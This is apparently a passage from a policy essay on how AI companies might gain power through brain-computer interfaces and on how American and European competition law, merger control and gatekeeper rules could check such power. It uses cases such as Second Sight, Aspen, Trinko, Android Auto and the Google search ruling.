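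The most impressive results come from a man with ALS who can barely speak. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* reports that he used an implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, with no researchers present, and kept a full-time job. The implant turned the words he tried to say into text at 56 words a minute, about a third of the speed of ordinary conversation. He rated 92% of the sentences as at least mostly correct. In formal tests, where he tried to say words shown on a screen, accuracy was over 99%. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* reports that another participant's implant reached 78 words a minute but got a quarter of the words wrong.

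These implants do not read private thoughts. The man had to try to speak, and he wanted the implant to decode his speech. *Consent in flux* distinguishes active interfaces like his, which require the user to perform a mental task, from passive ones, which measure ongoing brain activity without any effort from the user. Surveillance would need passive interfaces. Today's speech implants also send no signals into the brain, so they cannot change what a user thinks or feels.

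Wearables avoid surgery but get a poorer signal. The most common type uses electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical activity at the scalp. EEG measures the timing of brain activity well but its location badly, because the signal spreads out as it passes through the skull (Lesaja and Palmer, 2020, *Brain-Computer Interfaces and the Dangers of Neurocapitalism*). The startup Conduit hopes to overcome such limits by training AI on huge amounts of data from wearables. Bashkansky, who had just joined Conduit, predicts in *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (2026) that thought will be the main way people talk to AI within a couple of years. No published trial of a wearable comes close to the accuracy of the best speech implants.

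### Who owns the companies

Elon Musk controls the brain-implant maker Neuralink, the AI developer xAI and SpaceX, whose satellite network Ukraine's army depends on. xAI became part of SpaceX earlier in 2026, according to AP's *From rockets to brain implants* (2026).

The link between OpenAI and Merge Labs is looser. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) announced that the company was joining the startup's first funding round and would work with it on AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded Merge "in a personal capacity". Neither fact shows that OpenAI controls Merge. The startup raised $252 million, according to Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026), but it is at a very early stage. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* describes a couple of dozen employees exploring whether ultrasound can detect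 the behaviour of neurons, with added proteins to strengthen the signal.

*Tech oligarchs on the brain*, a 2026 editorial in a Norwegian medical journal, adds that Amazon founder Jeff Bezos co-owns the implant company Synchron. It also mentions the smart glasses that Meta launched in autumn 2025, whose wearers can instruct an AI with slight wrist movements. A wristband detects these movements from electrical signals in the muscles and doesn't measure the brain. But Meta makes the wristband, the glasses and the AI, and can sell them to anyone without surgery or a clinical trial. That makes Meta the most advanced example of an AI company that owns a device of this kind.

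No company dominates the market for implants. *Recent applications of neural interfaces in musculoskeletal disorders* lists trials of devices from Neuralink, Synchron, Blackrock Neurotech, Paradromics and Onward Medical. A patient may be able to choose among several suppliers before surgery but has only one afterwards.

### Depending on the company that maintains an implant

The American company Second Sight made the Argus II, an implant that gave some sight to people with a genetic eye disease. A camera on glasses sent images to electrodes on the retina. In a trial with 30 patients, 96% improved at locating objects and 57% at detecting movement, but only 23% at distinguishing patterns of stripes, according to *Visual Neurorestoration*. Their vision was still far from normal, but the improvement mattered to users, one of whom could see the stripes of a pedestrian crossing again.

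More than 350 people had received Second Sight's Argus II implant when the company dropped it. Second Sight began to phase out the implant in 2019, and in March 2020 it stopped offering upgrades and announced that it was dismissing more than 80 of its 108 employees. Users told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that they had heard the news from others, not from the company. Fierce Biotech's *'Fantastic technology and a lousy company'*, which summarises the magazine's investigation, reports that one man's video processor broke in November 2020 and he had to appeal to the public to find a refurbished one. Users could keep an implant that might stop working and interfere with medical scans, or have a risky and possibly painful operation to remove it.

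Accounts differ on how completely Second Sight abandoned its users. The company told IEEE Spectrum that it still had a limited number of external parts and gave "virtual support" to doctors. *Brain-computer interface commercialization* reports that it paused all technical support in 2020, which left some users blind again.

Second Sight dropped its users because it was short of money, not to make them obey, but the case is still good evidence of how much an implant's maker could demand. The loss L in the compliance rule was a person's remaining sight. A competitor could not easily take over the Argus II because one company supplied its parts and software.

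An implant also makes hold-up easier. Suppose a replacement costs $60,000, including surgery, and lasts ten years. The maker of the existing implant could charge up to $500 a month more for its software than a competitor before the user would save money by switching. It could charge more if the user feared another operation.

Neuralink's first user, Noland Arbaugh, shows what such a customer might lose. Before his operation in January 2024, he controlled a computer by tapping the screen with a stick in his mouth, as Vance describes in *The Merge*. With the implant, he can move a cursor by thinking about it. Some of the implant's threads later pulled out of his brain tissue, and Neuralink recovered the lost performance by changing its software. He therefore needs the company to maintain the device as well as leave it switched on.

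Implant developers know about this danger. In interviews for *Developer perspectives on the ethics of AI-driven neural implants*, one recalled the shock of a paralysed man who had to give up a brain-controlled exoskeleton when the trial ended. Another said his team had written continued access into its trial plans. A third thought companies did not necessarily deserve blame, because participants in early trials are told many times that they may not benefit before they agree to take part.

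Control over a few hundred patients does not give a company power over a country, but control over devices that important groups need for their work would matter more. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) reports that the American and Chinese militaries are considering brain-computer interfaces for silent communication and faster decisions, and that soldiers might use them to direct swarms of drones. An army that adopted such devices would depend on their supplier much as Ukraine depends on SpaceX. The army could limit the danger by using removable headsets and keeping ordinary controls.

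### Neural data that competitors cannot get

Lesaja and Palmer describe learning from deployment with neural data, in which more users lead to better software, which attracts more users. When a user leaves, it may be impossible to remove their data from the trained model, so the company could keep the benefit.

The loop favours companies with many users over those with detailed recordings of a few. Lesaja and Palmer compare each user to a painter with a single canvas, who can add detail but cannot produce a second painting. Several fairly detailed paintings are worth more than a single very detailed one. A company with a million wristband users may therefore have a stronger position than one with 30 implant users, even though each implant gives far better data.

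The companies' privacy rules put few limits on this collection. *Tech oligarchs on the brain* cites a 2024 survey of 30 neurotechnology companies, which found that 29 set no limits on the type or amount of neural data they could collect. Only one restricted resale of the data to third parties.

But neural data may be less of a barrier to competitors than this suggests. People's brains differ, so software that works for one person may work poorly for another. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* lists this as an unsolved problem. As long as each user has to train the software separately, data from earlier customers gives a company less of an advantage. A newcomer can also collect its own data by paying volunteers to wear headsets, though it could not easily do this with implants.

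There is also little reason so far to think that neural data make general AI models better. OpenAI expects mainly that AI will help Merge, by interpreting weak and noisy signals. Exclusive data could therefore help a company dominate brain interfaces without giving it a lead in frontier AI. The interface might still become a bottleneck. In one of Bashkansky's scenarios, set in 2030, AI companies train their models to work directly with Conduit's encoding of thoughts. If that encoding became the standard, every AI company would need Conduit's permission to reach users this way.

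### Monitoring pupils and workers

A supplier or employer could enforce its rules more easily if it could see whether people were obeying them. Some schools and employers have already tried using neurotechnology to monitor people. Some Chinese schools tested an EEG headband, designed by the company BrainCo, that reports pupils' attention to their teachers. One primary school stopped its trial in 2019 after public criticism. In 2018 the South China Morning Post reported that a Chinese power company had put sensors in workers' caps to detect changes in their emotions. The company credited the system with a large rise in profits, but other factors may have contributed. Mining companies have used a similar headband, SmartCap, for the simpler task of warning truck drivers when they are getting tired.

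There is little public evidence on how accurate attention monitoring is. Erler and Müller cite doubts about whether these headbands measure brain activity reliably. Even an accurate measurement of attention may not show what a person is attending to, so a pupil absorbed in a phone could look the same as one absorbed in algebra. An employer who punished people based on these readings would often punish the wrong ones.

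Inaccurate devices can still make people obey. Erler and Müller point out that pupils may concentrate harder simply because they know someone is monitoring them. A headband that measured nothing could have the same effect as long as the pupils believed it worked. Monitoring is therefore the most immediate danger from neurotechnology, since it needs only a cheap wearable and someone with the authority to make others wear it.

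### Could brain devices make a dictatorship permanent?

The most detailed argument that neurotechnology could help dictators stay in power comes from Rafferty (2021), who co-founded the charity LEEP. The economist Bryan Caplan suggested in 2008 that brain scanning might do this at some point in the next thousand years. Rafferty thinks the danger could arrive within a century and includes brain stimulation as well as scanning.

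In his scenario, companies sell cheap interfaces to the public, and a government requisitions the data or forces people to accept implants. Software searches the recordings for thoughts hostile to the state. The government can use the implants to cause pain when such thoughts occur, or to produce loyalty and suppress anger so that they never form. Officials could not plan a coup, and captured rebels would willingly lead the police to their friends. Nuclear weapons would deter foreign armies, so nobody inside or outside the country could remove the regime.

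Rafferty concludes that all countries might eventually become dictatorships. If 0.5% of free countries fell to dictatorship each year and 1% of dictatorships became free, two-thirds of countries would be free in the long run, because as many would then become free each year as fell to dictatorship. But if brain implants stopped dictatorships from ever becoming free, only 37% of the countries that started free would still be free after 200 years, and eventually none would be.

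The result holds only if dictatorships can never become free. If even 0.1% of them became free each year, a sixth of countries would be free in the long run. The argument also assumes that free countries cannot make themselves more stable. For example, officers in a democracy might volunteer for the same kind of mind-reading to prove they were not planning a coup.

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) gives AI a larger role, warning of a "totalitarian feedback loop" in which an AI system shapes what people perceive and uses data on their compliance to improve its methods. Outsiders would also find it almost impossible to audit a company or state that owned the model, the data and the brain interface. This scenario is the closest to a quasi-monopoly, but the paper presents it as a possible risk and offers no evidence that such a loop exists.

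Nobody has shown that a device can detect political disloyalty in an unwilling person, although Rafferty expects brain surveillance to find dissent "without fail". Even a small error rate would produce many false accusations if few people were disloyal. Suppose 1,000 of a ministry's 100,000 employees secretly oppose the government, and a device classifies 90% of each group correctly. It would identify 900 opponents but also flag 9,900 loyal employees, so 11 of every 12 people flagged would be loyal. A brutal government might accept that, or use the device only to decide whom to investigate. The device would also miss 100 opponents, who would then know that they could avoid detection.

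No one has shown that brain stimulation can create loyalty to a particular leader. Existing implants can relieve tremor and sometimes change mood, and Rafferty cites experiments from the 1960s that provoked emotions. But an attitude towards a government is much more specific than a feeling of calm or fear, and each person's brain probably represents it differently. Causing pain would be technically easier and would be enough for punishment, but the government would still have to find out whom to punish.

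The number of operations needed is another obstacle, though engineers might overcome it. Since 1997, surgeons have given deep brain stimulation to fewer than 9,000 people a year on average. At that rate, implanting everyone in a country of 50 million would take almost 6,000 years. Musk said at the end of 2025 that Neuralink would begin mass production and fully automate the surgery in 2026. If one robot could implant 3,000 people a year, about 1,700 robots could implant everyone in ten years.

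The hardest step to explain is how the government would get the implants into people's heads. A state that can force millions of citizens to have brain surgery already has the obedience that the implants are supposed to provide. Voluntary adoption would avoid this problem, but healthy consumers are more likely to buy wearables, which they can take off, than to have an operation. A more realistic danger is that a government would implant a smaller group it already has power over, such as prisoners, soldiers or senior officials.

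Rafferty considers several defences and doubts most of them. Governments could ban non-medical implants, but they often suspend such protections in a crisis. Companies could offer good wearables that only record, though these might increase the demand for implants. Rebels could disable the devices with an electromagnetic pulse or a cyberattack. He does not discuss the dictator's dependence on whoever maintains the system. If one company supplied the implants and the AI that ran them, it might be able to turn the population against the government, or threaten to.

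### What phones and AI assistants already provide

A company can learn a great deal about people without access to their brains. Lesaja and Palmer cite a 2013 study that used people's Facebook "Likes" to predict their religion, political views, sexual orientation and drug use. *Tech oligarchs on the brain* mentions brain-scanning studies that could also detect political ideology and sexual orientation, but a scanner is far more expensive than a list of Likes. Many people also tell AI assistants directly about their work, health and relationships.

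Influence does not require an implant either. Takshashila's *Technological power in today’s world is much too concentrated* observes that social media have transformed society with only an indirect interface to the brain. Biased advice from an AI assistant is cheaper than implant surgery and reaches more people. An assistant that holds years of its user's files is also already hard to leave.

Neurotechnology would add most where people now have some control over what they reveal. A person can avoid typing an opinion or leave a phone at home, but cannot easily stop a passive sensor from recording a reaction. Lesaja and Palmer imagine a heart-rate monitor that detects a wearer's response to an advertisement, so that the advertiser learns at once which message worked. A good brain sensor might do this better. Implants would also be harder to give up than a phone. For the next several years,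 however, phones and AI assistants will probably give a quasi-monopoly most of the power over a population that brain devices could, because billions of people use phones and very few have implants that record brain activity.

### What neural-data laws cover

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information from it. In August 2023 its Supreme Court applied the amendment to Emotiv, an American company that sells EEG headsets. Guido Girardi, a former senator, had bought one, and Emotiv stored his recordings in its cloud. He could not export them without a paid licence, a small example of the lock-in that protects a dominant supplier. The court, however, treated the case as one about privacy and consent. It ordered Emotiv to delete his data and held that the company needed specific consent to use such data for research, even in anonymous form.

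In the United States, Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025, but the definitions differ. Connecticut's law covers only measurements of the brain and spinal cord. California's also covers measurements of other nerves, so it probably applies to Meta's wristband. Colorado protects neural data only when a company uses them, or intends to use them, to identify people. California excludes information that a company infers from other sources, so a conclusion about someone's politics drawn from their browsing is not neural data, even if it is accurate.

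UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It advises against non-medical use by children and warns employers against using the technology to monitor productivity. It would rule out much of what schools and companies have tried, but it is not binding. The European Union's AI Act, which is binding, has banned most AI systems that infer emotions at work or in schools since February 2025. Attention is arguably not an emotion, so a headband that measures only concentration might still be legal.

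The Chilean ruling and the American state laws do little about market power because they regulate how a company may use neural data, not how many companies there are or how easily customers can leave. California and Colorado do let people obtain a portable copy of their data, but old recordings may be of little use to a new supplier whose electrodes sit in a different part of the brain. Restrictions on selling data could even favor the largest company, which collects its own, over smaller competitors that need to buy it. None of these laws would have forced Second Sight to keep repairing the Argus II. If an AI company bought the leading implant makers, or used its control of their devices to exclude competitors, the authorities would have to rely on competition law.

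## Which uses of AI market power does competition law forbid?

Competition law allows a company to have market power but forbids some of the ways it can win or keep that power and, in Europe, some of the ways it can exploit its customers. An AI supplier may therefore break the law if it cuts off a competitor, but usually doesn't if it cuts off a critic, even if the critic loses more.

American and European authorities have four main tools:

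| Tool | What someone must prove | How long it takes | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 2 of the US Sherman Act | The company has monopoly power and won or kept it by excluding competitors | Often five years or more, with appeals | Court orders, including break-ups; triple damages for victims |
| Article 102 of the EU treaty | The company is dominant and abused its position | Often longer than in the US | Orders to stop; fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover; damages in national courts |
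| Merger control | The merger would probably reduce competition substantially | Usually months | A ban, or approval on conditions such as selling part of the business |
| Gatekeeper rules in the EU and UK | The company meets the criteria for a gatekeeper, and later that it broke a rule | Months to designate it, then six months to a year or more per breach | Orders to comply; fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches in the EU |

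### Monopoly in America, dominance in Europe

Section 2 of the Sherman Act (1890) makes it a crime to "monopolize, or attempt to monopolize" any part of trade. The U.S. Code's *Monopolizing trade a felony; penalty* (2023) sets maximum penalties of $100 million for a company, and $1 million and ten years in prison for a person. Criminal cases are rare, and the government usually asks a court to "prevent and restrain" the violation under the U.S. Code's *Jurisdiction of courts; duty of United States attorneys; procedure* (2000). Businesses harmed by the violation can sue for three times their loss.

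Under the leading modern U.S. Supreme Court ruling, *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004, known as Trinko), a company commits the offence of monopolization only if it has monopoly power in a defined market and deliberately gained or kept that power by something other than "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". A company that simply built the best AI can therefore keep its monopoly and charge monopoly prices. The Court considered such prices useful because the hope of charging them encourages people to take risks.

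Article 102 forbids companies to abuse a dominant position. On 3 September 2026 the Commission adopted its first guidelines on the ways dominant companies may not exclude competitors, then withdrew its 2009 guidance, according to the European Commission's *Application of Article 102 TFEU*. According to Truth on the Market's *Competing Too Well* (2026), the test has three stages: an authority must show that the company is dominant, it must show that the company's conduct distorts competition, and the company can then try to justify that conduct.

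A dominant company can act largely independently of its competitors and customers. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026), a market share of 50% or more over a sustained period is normally enough to prove dominance. A share below 40% is usually too small, but the Commission makes an exception for companies on which customers generally depend. This exception could apply to an AI supplier with a small share if many customers depend on it, but not if only one does.

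These shares depend on how a court defines the market. Suppose a company sells $8 billion of the $10 billion of AI agents bought each year, a share of 80%. If the court decides that ordinary software would serve customers equally well, the market also includes the $30 billion a year they spend on that software, and the company's share falls to 20%. The European Commission also accepts that a high share may mean little in a fast-growing market where products change quickly. An AI company could make this argument by pointing to OpenAI, whose large lead with GPT-4 disappeared in little more than a year.

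### Must a company supply its competitors?

The legal rule closest to access denial is the one on refusal to supply. By default, American law lets a company choose its customers. Section 2 mostly restricts what companies may do to their competitors and requires them to help competitors only in limited circumstances, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States and the Federal Trade Commission* explains.

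The main exception comes from a dispute between two ski companies in Aspen, Colorado. The larger company owned three of the town's four ski mountains, and Highlands owned the fourth. For years they sold a joint ticket. The larger company then offered Highlands a share of the revenue far below its historical average, and ended the joint ticket when Highlands refused. It also refused to sell Highlands its lift tickets, even at full retail price. Highlands' market share fell from 20.5% to 11% in four years. A jury put Highlands' loss at $2.5 million, which the judge tripled, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the verdict in 1985. Because the larger company had turned down sales, the jury could infer that it wanted to weaken a competitor.

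In Trinko the Court placed the Aspen case "at or near the outer boundary" of what section 2 forbids. A 1996 law required Verizon, the local telephone company in New York, to share its network with competitors. Verizon allegedly filled competitors' orders late, or not at all, to discourage customers from using them, much as an AI supplier might secretly degrade a competitor's service. The Court found no violation of the Sherman Act. Verizon had never dealt with these competitors by choice, so the Court could not infer its motives from its bad service. Finding a violation would also have required judges to supervise a huge number of technical orders daily, which the Court thought they were unsuited to do.

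The Court also reasoned that an antitrust case would have added little, because telephone regulators had already dealt with the problem and made Verizon pay $10 million to its competitors and $3 million to the Treasury. That reason would not help an AI company today, because no regulator supervises AI suppliers' service to competitors in this way.

Trinko made refusals to deal much harder to challenge. In 1992 the Court had written that a monopolist could refuse to deal with a competitor only for "legitimate competitive reasons". *Refusals to Deal* describes the Court's later change of view as radical. *Deconstructing Trinko* (2024) attributes the change to a belief that the pursuit of monopoly profits drives innovation and that courts should therefore defer to a monopolist's decisions about its customers.

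A federal court hearing a case against Facebook condensed these rulings into a three-part test, which Slawson's *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* applies to compute. The monopolist must have supplied the competitor before, by choice and presumably at a profit, and must still sell the product to similar customers. The "only conceivable rationale" for its refusal must be to sacrifice short-term profit in order to harm competition.

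Suppose Microsoft dominated cloud computing and cut off every AI developer except OpenAI, even though it had compute to spare. Slawson thinks the excluded developers would easily win a lawsuit. If Microsoft moved the compute to its own AI division and greatly improved its models, Microsoft would win. But if its models barely improved, it could still claim it had hoped they would improve more. Slawson expects such cases to be very hard for the developers to win. The test also gives a cautious monopolist a reason never to supply competitors, because it can be held liable only if it starts supplying them and then stops.

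European law had a similarly strict rule until recently. Oscar Bronner, who published a small Austrian newspaper, wanted a larger publisher to deliver it through the country's only national home-delivery network. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against him in 1998. As the European Commission now summarises the rule, a refusal to supply is illegal only if the competitor cannot compete without the input and the refusal is capable of eliminating all effective competition from that competitor. A substitute normally defeats the claim even if it is worse or more expensive, and Bronner could use the post, shops and kiosks.

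A 2025 judgment limited this rule to things a company has developed solely for its own use. The energy company Enel had an app, JuicePass, that helped drivers find charging stations. Google refused Enel's request to make the app work with Android Auto, which displays phone apps on a car's screen, and Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €102 million. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025) that such a refusal can be an abuse even if the app can survive without the platform, because Google built Android Auto for other companies to use. The refusal can also be an abuse if the app's business keeps growing.

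Google could still justify a refusal if the connection would endanger the platform's security or was technically impossible. Otherwise, it had to develop the necessary software template within a reasonable time and could charge an appropriate price for it. *CJEU Ruling Supports Third-Party Access to Dominant Digital Platforms* (Vandenborre, Frese and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a dominant company is likely to break the law if it opens a platform and later hinders particular users.

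A competitor therefore has a much stronger claim to a model that a developer sells than to one the developer keeps for itself. To get access to an unreleased model, the competitor would have to meet Bronner's conditions. It would probably fail because it could use a slightly worse model, even if exclusive use of the better one let the developer pull ahead.

### A newspaper and a rival lose access

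Suppose a company called Acme supplies 80% of AI agent services in both the United States and the EU. A newspaper uses Acme's agents to manage subscriptions and translate articles. After the newspaper publishes an investigation of Acme's founder, Acme closes the newspaper's account. A year later, Acme closes the account of Tern, a start-up that runs a shopping agent on Acme's service and has begun to win Acme's customers.

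Both could probably prove that Acme has a monopoly or a dominant position, if the court accepted that AI agents are a separate market that is hard to enter. The newspaper would have difficulty showing that Acme used that position illegally.

The newspaper would almost certainly lose under the Sherman Act. It doesn't sell AI agents, so cutting it off doesn't strengthen Acme's monopoly. If Acme's agents summarise the news, the newspaper could argue that the two companies compete for readers, but it would have to show a dangerous probability that Acme would monopolise news as well. It might do better under contract law, as the refiner Nayara did in Delhi, unless Acme's terms allow Acme to close any account.

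The newspaper would have a much better case if Acme had punished it for trying another company's agents. *Unilateral refusals* (Collins, 2014) lists the 1951 case Lorain Journal among the exceptions to the freedom to refuse to deal. An Ohio newspaper with a local monopoly had turned away advertisers who also advertised on a new radio station. The Supreme Court ruled against the Ohio paper, which was using its customers' dependence to destroy a competitor.

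European law gives the newspaper more arguments because Article 102 also covers exploitation of customers, including unfair terms. The newspaper could claim that a term allowing Acme to drop its critics is unfair. If other newspapers kept their agents, it could also claim that Acme discriminated against it and put it at a competitive disadvantage. JD Supra's *Antitrust Authorities Target Both Exploitative And Exclusionary Abuses Of Dominance* reports that a senior Commission official described a "pivot" in December 2025 towards pursuing exploitation as well as exclusion.

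In a 1978 precedent, the Court of Justice ruled against United Brands, a banana company that had stopped supplying a Danish distributor after the distributor helped promote a competitor's fruit. The court held that a dominant company could not drop a long-standing customer whose orders were normal. But United Brands was defending its market against a competitor, while Acme was only taking revenge, so the newspaper's case would be possible but uncertain.

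Tern's case is easier because cutting it off removes a competitor. In the United States, Tern can show that Acme used to supply it voluntarily and still supplies similar companies. Suppose Tern paid $20 million a year for a service that cost Acme $12 million to provide. By cutting Tern off, Acme gave up $8 million a year in profit, and Tern can argue that only the hope of eliminating a competitor explains this. Acme will look for another explanation, such as that it needed the compute for its own models or that Tern had copied its technology. If the judge finds one of these conceivable, Tern may lose.

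In the EU, Tern would have to show that the cut-off was capable of harming competition, but not that no other motive was conceivable. It also wouldn't have to show that Acme's service was indispensable, because Acme built the service for other companies to use. The Commission's examples of possible abuse include a dominant company cutting off an existing customer that competes with it and places ordinary orders. If Tern showed that the cut-off could harm competition, Acme could try to prove a genuine justification, such as a threat to security.

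If Acme had never supplied any outside company, Tern would have almost no claim in the United States and would have to meet Bronner's strict conditions in the EU.

### Acting before the harm is done

Merger control can prevent a company from gaining power, while lawsuits deal with conduct that has already happened. American law forbids acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition, and EU law forbids those that would significantly impede it. The American authorities have 30 days for a first review of most large mergers, and the European Commission has 25 working days. A full investigation takes months more. In December 2026 the Commission adopted new merger guidelines to reflect changes in global competition, according to *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (EUbusiness, 2026).

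Merger control would be more useful if Acme tried to buy Tern than against Carvalho's "AI black hole", in which AI companies gradually buy up much of the economy. Authorities usually judge each purchase by its effect on competition in particular markets. If Acme bought a farm, a hotel chain and a bus company, each purchase might leave competition in its market unchanged while Acme's total wealth and political influence kept growing. Merger control also doesn't apply when a company grows by winning customers or building its own data centres.

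Gatekeeper rules govern a company's everyday conduct without requiring authorities to prove a new abuse of dominance each time. The EU's Digital Markets Act presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it is large enough and its service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. A gatekeeper must obey a list of duties, such as not unfairly ranking its own products above competitors'. In March 2025 the Commission used the act to order Apple to open features such as AirDrop to other companies' headsets and smartwatches, according to Eubelius' *Shaping interoperability* (2025).

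The act covers virtual assistants, a category that probably includes many AI agents. If the Commission designated Acme's assistant, Tern might be able to insist on connecting its service to the same features that Acme's own services use. The newspaper would gain less, because the duty to offer business users fair conditions of access applies to app stores, search engines and social networks, but not to assistants.

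The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 is more flexible. After an investigation of up to nine months, the Competition and Markets Authority can designate a company that has "substantial and entrenched market power" and a strategically important position in a digital activity. The authority then writes rules for that particular company. It can forbid discrimination between users and require a fair complaints procedure. Such rules could stop Acme from dropping a newspaper without giving reasons, and the newspaper wouldn't have to show that it competed with Acme. But the authority would have to designate Acme and write the rules before Acme acted.

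### What competition law does not reach

In the United States, a company with a lawful monopoly can also exploit customers who have come to depend on it. If an accounting firm replaced its staff with an AI service and the supplier then raised the price, the firm could not sue under section 2 merely because of the increase. In Europe the firm could complain that the price was excessive, but a court would have to decide what price was fair for a service with few comparable suppliers.

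Political power is not an offence either. A company does not violate section 2 by giving officials biased advice or by becoming so important that a government is afraid to tax it. American courts have also exempted most lobbying from antitrust law since 1961, even when a company lobbies for a law that would ruin its competitors. Break-ups and merger bans can reduce the wealth behind political influence, so Cohen seems too pessimistic in calling the power of technology oligarchs "largely impervious" to the traditional tools of economic regulation. But an authority must find a harm to competition before it can impose either one.

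Competition law mostly does not apply to governments when they act as governments rather than as businesses. Article 102 also does not apply when legislation forces a company to cut off a customer, because the European Commission does not treat the decision as the company's own. Anthropic could make a similar argument about withdrawing its two models in June 2026, although the European courts developed this exception mainly for laws inside the EU. A company that restricts its service after an informal request from the White House has a weaker defence, because no law required it to. A state that wants to use a supplier against foreigners can strengthen the supplier's defence by issuing a formal order.

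Even a successful case may come too late. The Italian proceedings over Android Auto began in May 2019, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CJEU issued ruling in investigation into Google for abuse of dominance*. OpenAI's best model at the time was GPT-2. The proceedings ended in October 2025, when Italy's highest administrative court largely upheld the decision against Google, according to Conventus Law's *The administrative court of appeal has confirmed the AGCM's decision*. Highlands waited six years for its final victory, and the Court of Justice ruled on Google's appeal over its Android phone system eight years after the Commission's decision.

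Judges and authorities can issue temporary orders while a case continues, but the claimant has to show early on that the case is strong and that there is a risk of irreparable harm. The Commission first used this power under its present rules in 2019, fifteen years after they took effect.

Damages may also be too small to deter a company. Suppose Acme would gain $300 million by driving Tern out of business, and Tern would lose $50 million. Triple damages would be $150 million, so Acme would still profit even if it were certain to lose the case. A European fine could be far larger, up to $5 billion if Acme had a worldwide turnover of $50 billion.

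A court could instead order Acme to supply Tern, but it would have to decide which model Tern gets, at what price, and who goes first when compute is scarce. The U.S. Supreme Court warned in Trinko against making judges into "central planners". By the time a court had settled these details, Tern might have gone bankrupt or Acme might have moved on to a better model.

### Should the law protect only consumers?

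Some of these limits are deliberate. Since the late 1970s, American courts have mostly treated antitrust as a way to protect consumers from higher prices, worse products and less innovation. Supporters value this approach for its predictability, because a company can estimate how its conduct will affect prices more easily than how a judge will view its political influence. In Trinko, the Supreme Court also worried that mistaken judgments would discourage the competition that antitrust law is meant to protect. If Acme risked a lawsuit whenever it became more powerful, it might stop improving its agents.

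Critics want competition law to limit private power as well. Senator John Sherman, for whom the Sherman Act is named, argued in 1890 that a country that would not endure a king should not endure one over production and trade. Marciniak describes how an AI company can exercise "private governance" when it uses its terms of service to decide which research people may do or whose account to suspend. He considers competition enforcement necessary but not sufficient. The problem may also show up in prices only after customers have become dependent.

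The EU is somewhere in between. The Commission's guidelines refer to the public interest and other businesses as well as consumers. They also cite a 2022 judgment against Google in which the court linked plurality in a democratic society to people's access to more than one online source of information. The law firm Freshfields thinks the Commission emphasised the case law that favours enforcement so that it could intervene more easily. But the draft guidelines would have let the Commission presume harm from five types of conduct unless the company proved otherwise, and the final version softened this approach, according to White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* (2026).

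The choice between these aims makes little difference to Tern. Consumers benefit from having another supplier, so both sides can object when Acme uses its monopoly to eliminate one. The two sides disagree about the newspaper, but a law that protected only consumers could still help it if that law also covered exploitation. The Commission counts businesses that use a product as consumers of it, so the newspaper is one of Acme's consumers. In the United States, the newspaper loses mainly because section 2 covers excluding competitors and not exploiting customers.

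A broader power to punish companies for being too powerful would also be dangerous, because governments could use it against companies they dislike. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows how an administration can use a law about security risks against a supplier that refuses its terms. The British approach reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. An authority could publish a rule against cutting off customers for their criticism, and a court could check whether Acme had broken it without deciding how much power is too much.

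## What have competition authorities done about AI so far?

Authorities have used all four of these tools on companies in the AI industry, but their clearest success came before ChatGPT was released. In September 2020, Nvidia agreed to pay $40 billion for Arm, a British company whose processor designs other chipmakers license. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law alongside the Justice Department, sued to stop the purchase in December 2021. British and European authorities were also investigating it in depth. Nvidia abandoned the deal in February 2022, so it did not gain control of designs that its competitors need.

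Since then, the American authorities have won two monopoly cases against Google and lost one against Meta. They failed to break up either company.

### Google's payments for search

Google pays phone makers and browser developers to make its search engine the default. In 2021 it paid them more than $26 billion. The Justice Department and 11 states sued in October 2020, and Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google's exclusive contracts had illegally protected its monopoly. About half of American searches started in places that the contracts covered, such as the search box in Apple's Safari browser. Each search gave Google data for improving its results, so the contracts kept competitors short of the data they needed to catch up.

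The department asked Mehta to make Google sell its browser, Chrome, and to ban nearly all the payments. It also wanted Google to sell its phone operating system, Android, if competition had not recovered after five years. Mehta refused all three requests in September 2025. In *United States v. Google LLC*, Mehta (2025) explained that a court needs strong evidence that illegal conduct caused a monopoly before it orders a break-up. Google's contracts had contributed to its monopoly, but so had the quality of its search engine and Microsoft's slow start on smartphones. He also feared that Chrome would become much worse under a new owner, because it depends on Google's servers, security systems and engineers.

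The rise of AI chatbots made Mehta more willing to let the payments continue. At the 2023 trial, no witness had described chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines. By the 2025 hearing, they were answering questions that people used to ask Google, and their developers were raising huge sums. Mehta hoped this meant Google could no longer simply outbid a competitor with a better product. He also thought a ban on the payments might backfire, because Apple would probably have kept Google as its default anyway, and Google would have saved tens of billions of dollars.

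But AI also led Mehta to extend the remedies beyond search. Google may not make exclusive deals for its Gemini app, so a phone maker can install Gemini and ChatGPT side by side. AI companies can also qualify for the help that Google must now give its search competitors. In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Mehta wrote that OpenAI should have no trouble renewing its eligibility each year.

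Google must help competitors with what witnesses called the "80-20 problem". A company can fairly quickly build a web index that answers 80% of searches, but the other 20% require obscure pages that are hard to find. Google must give each qualified competitor a one-time list of the pages in its index, with details such as when it last visited them. The competitor still has to collect the pages itself. Google must also share some data on what users searched for and clicked, and sell search results to competitors while they build their own systems. The judgment lasts six years.

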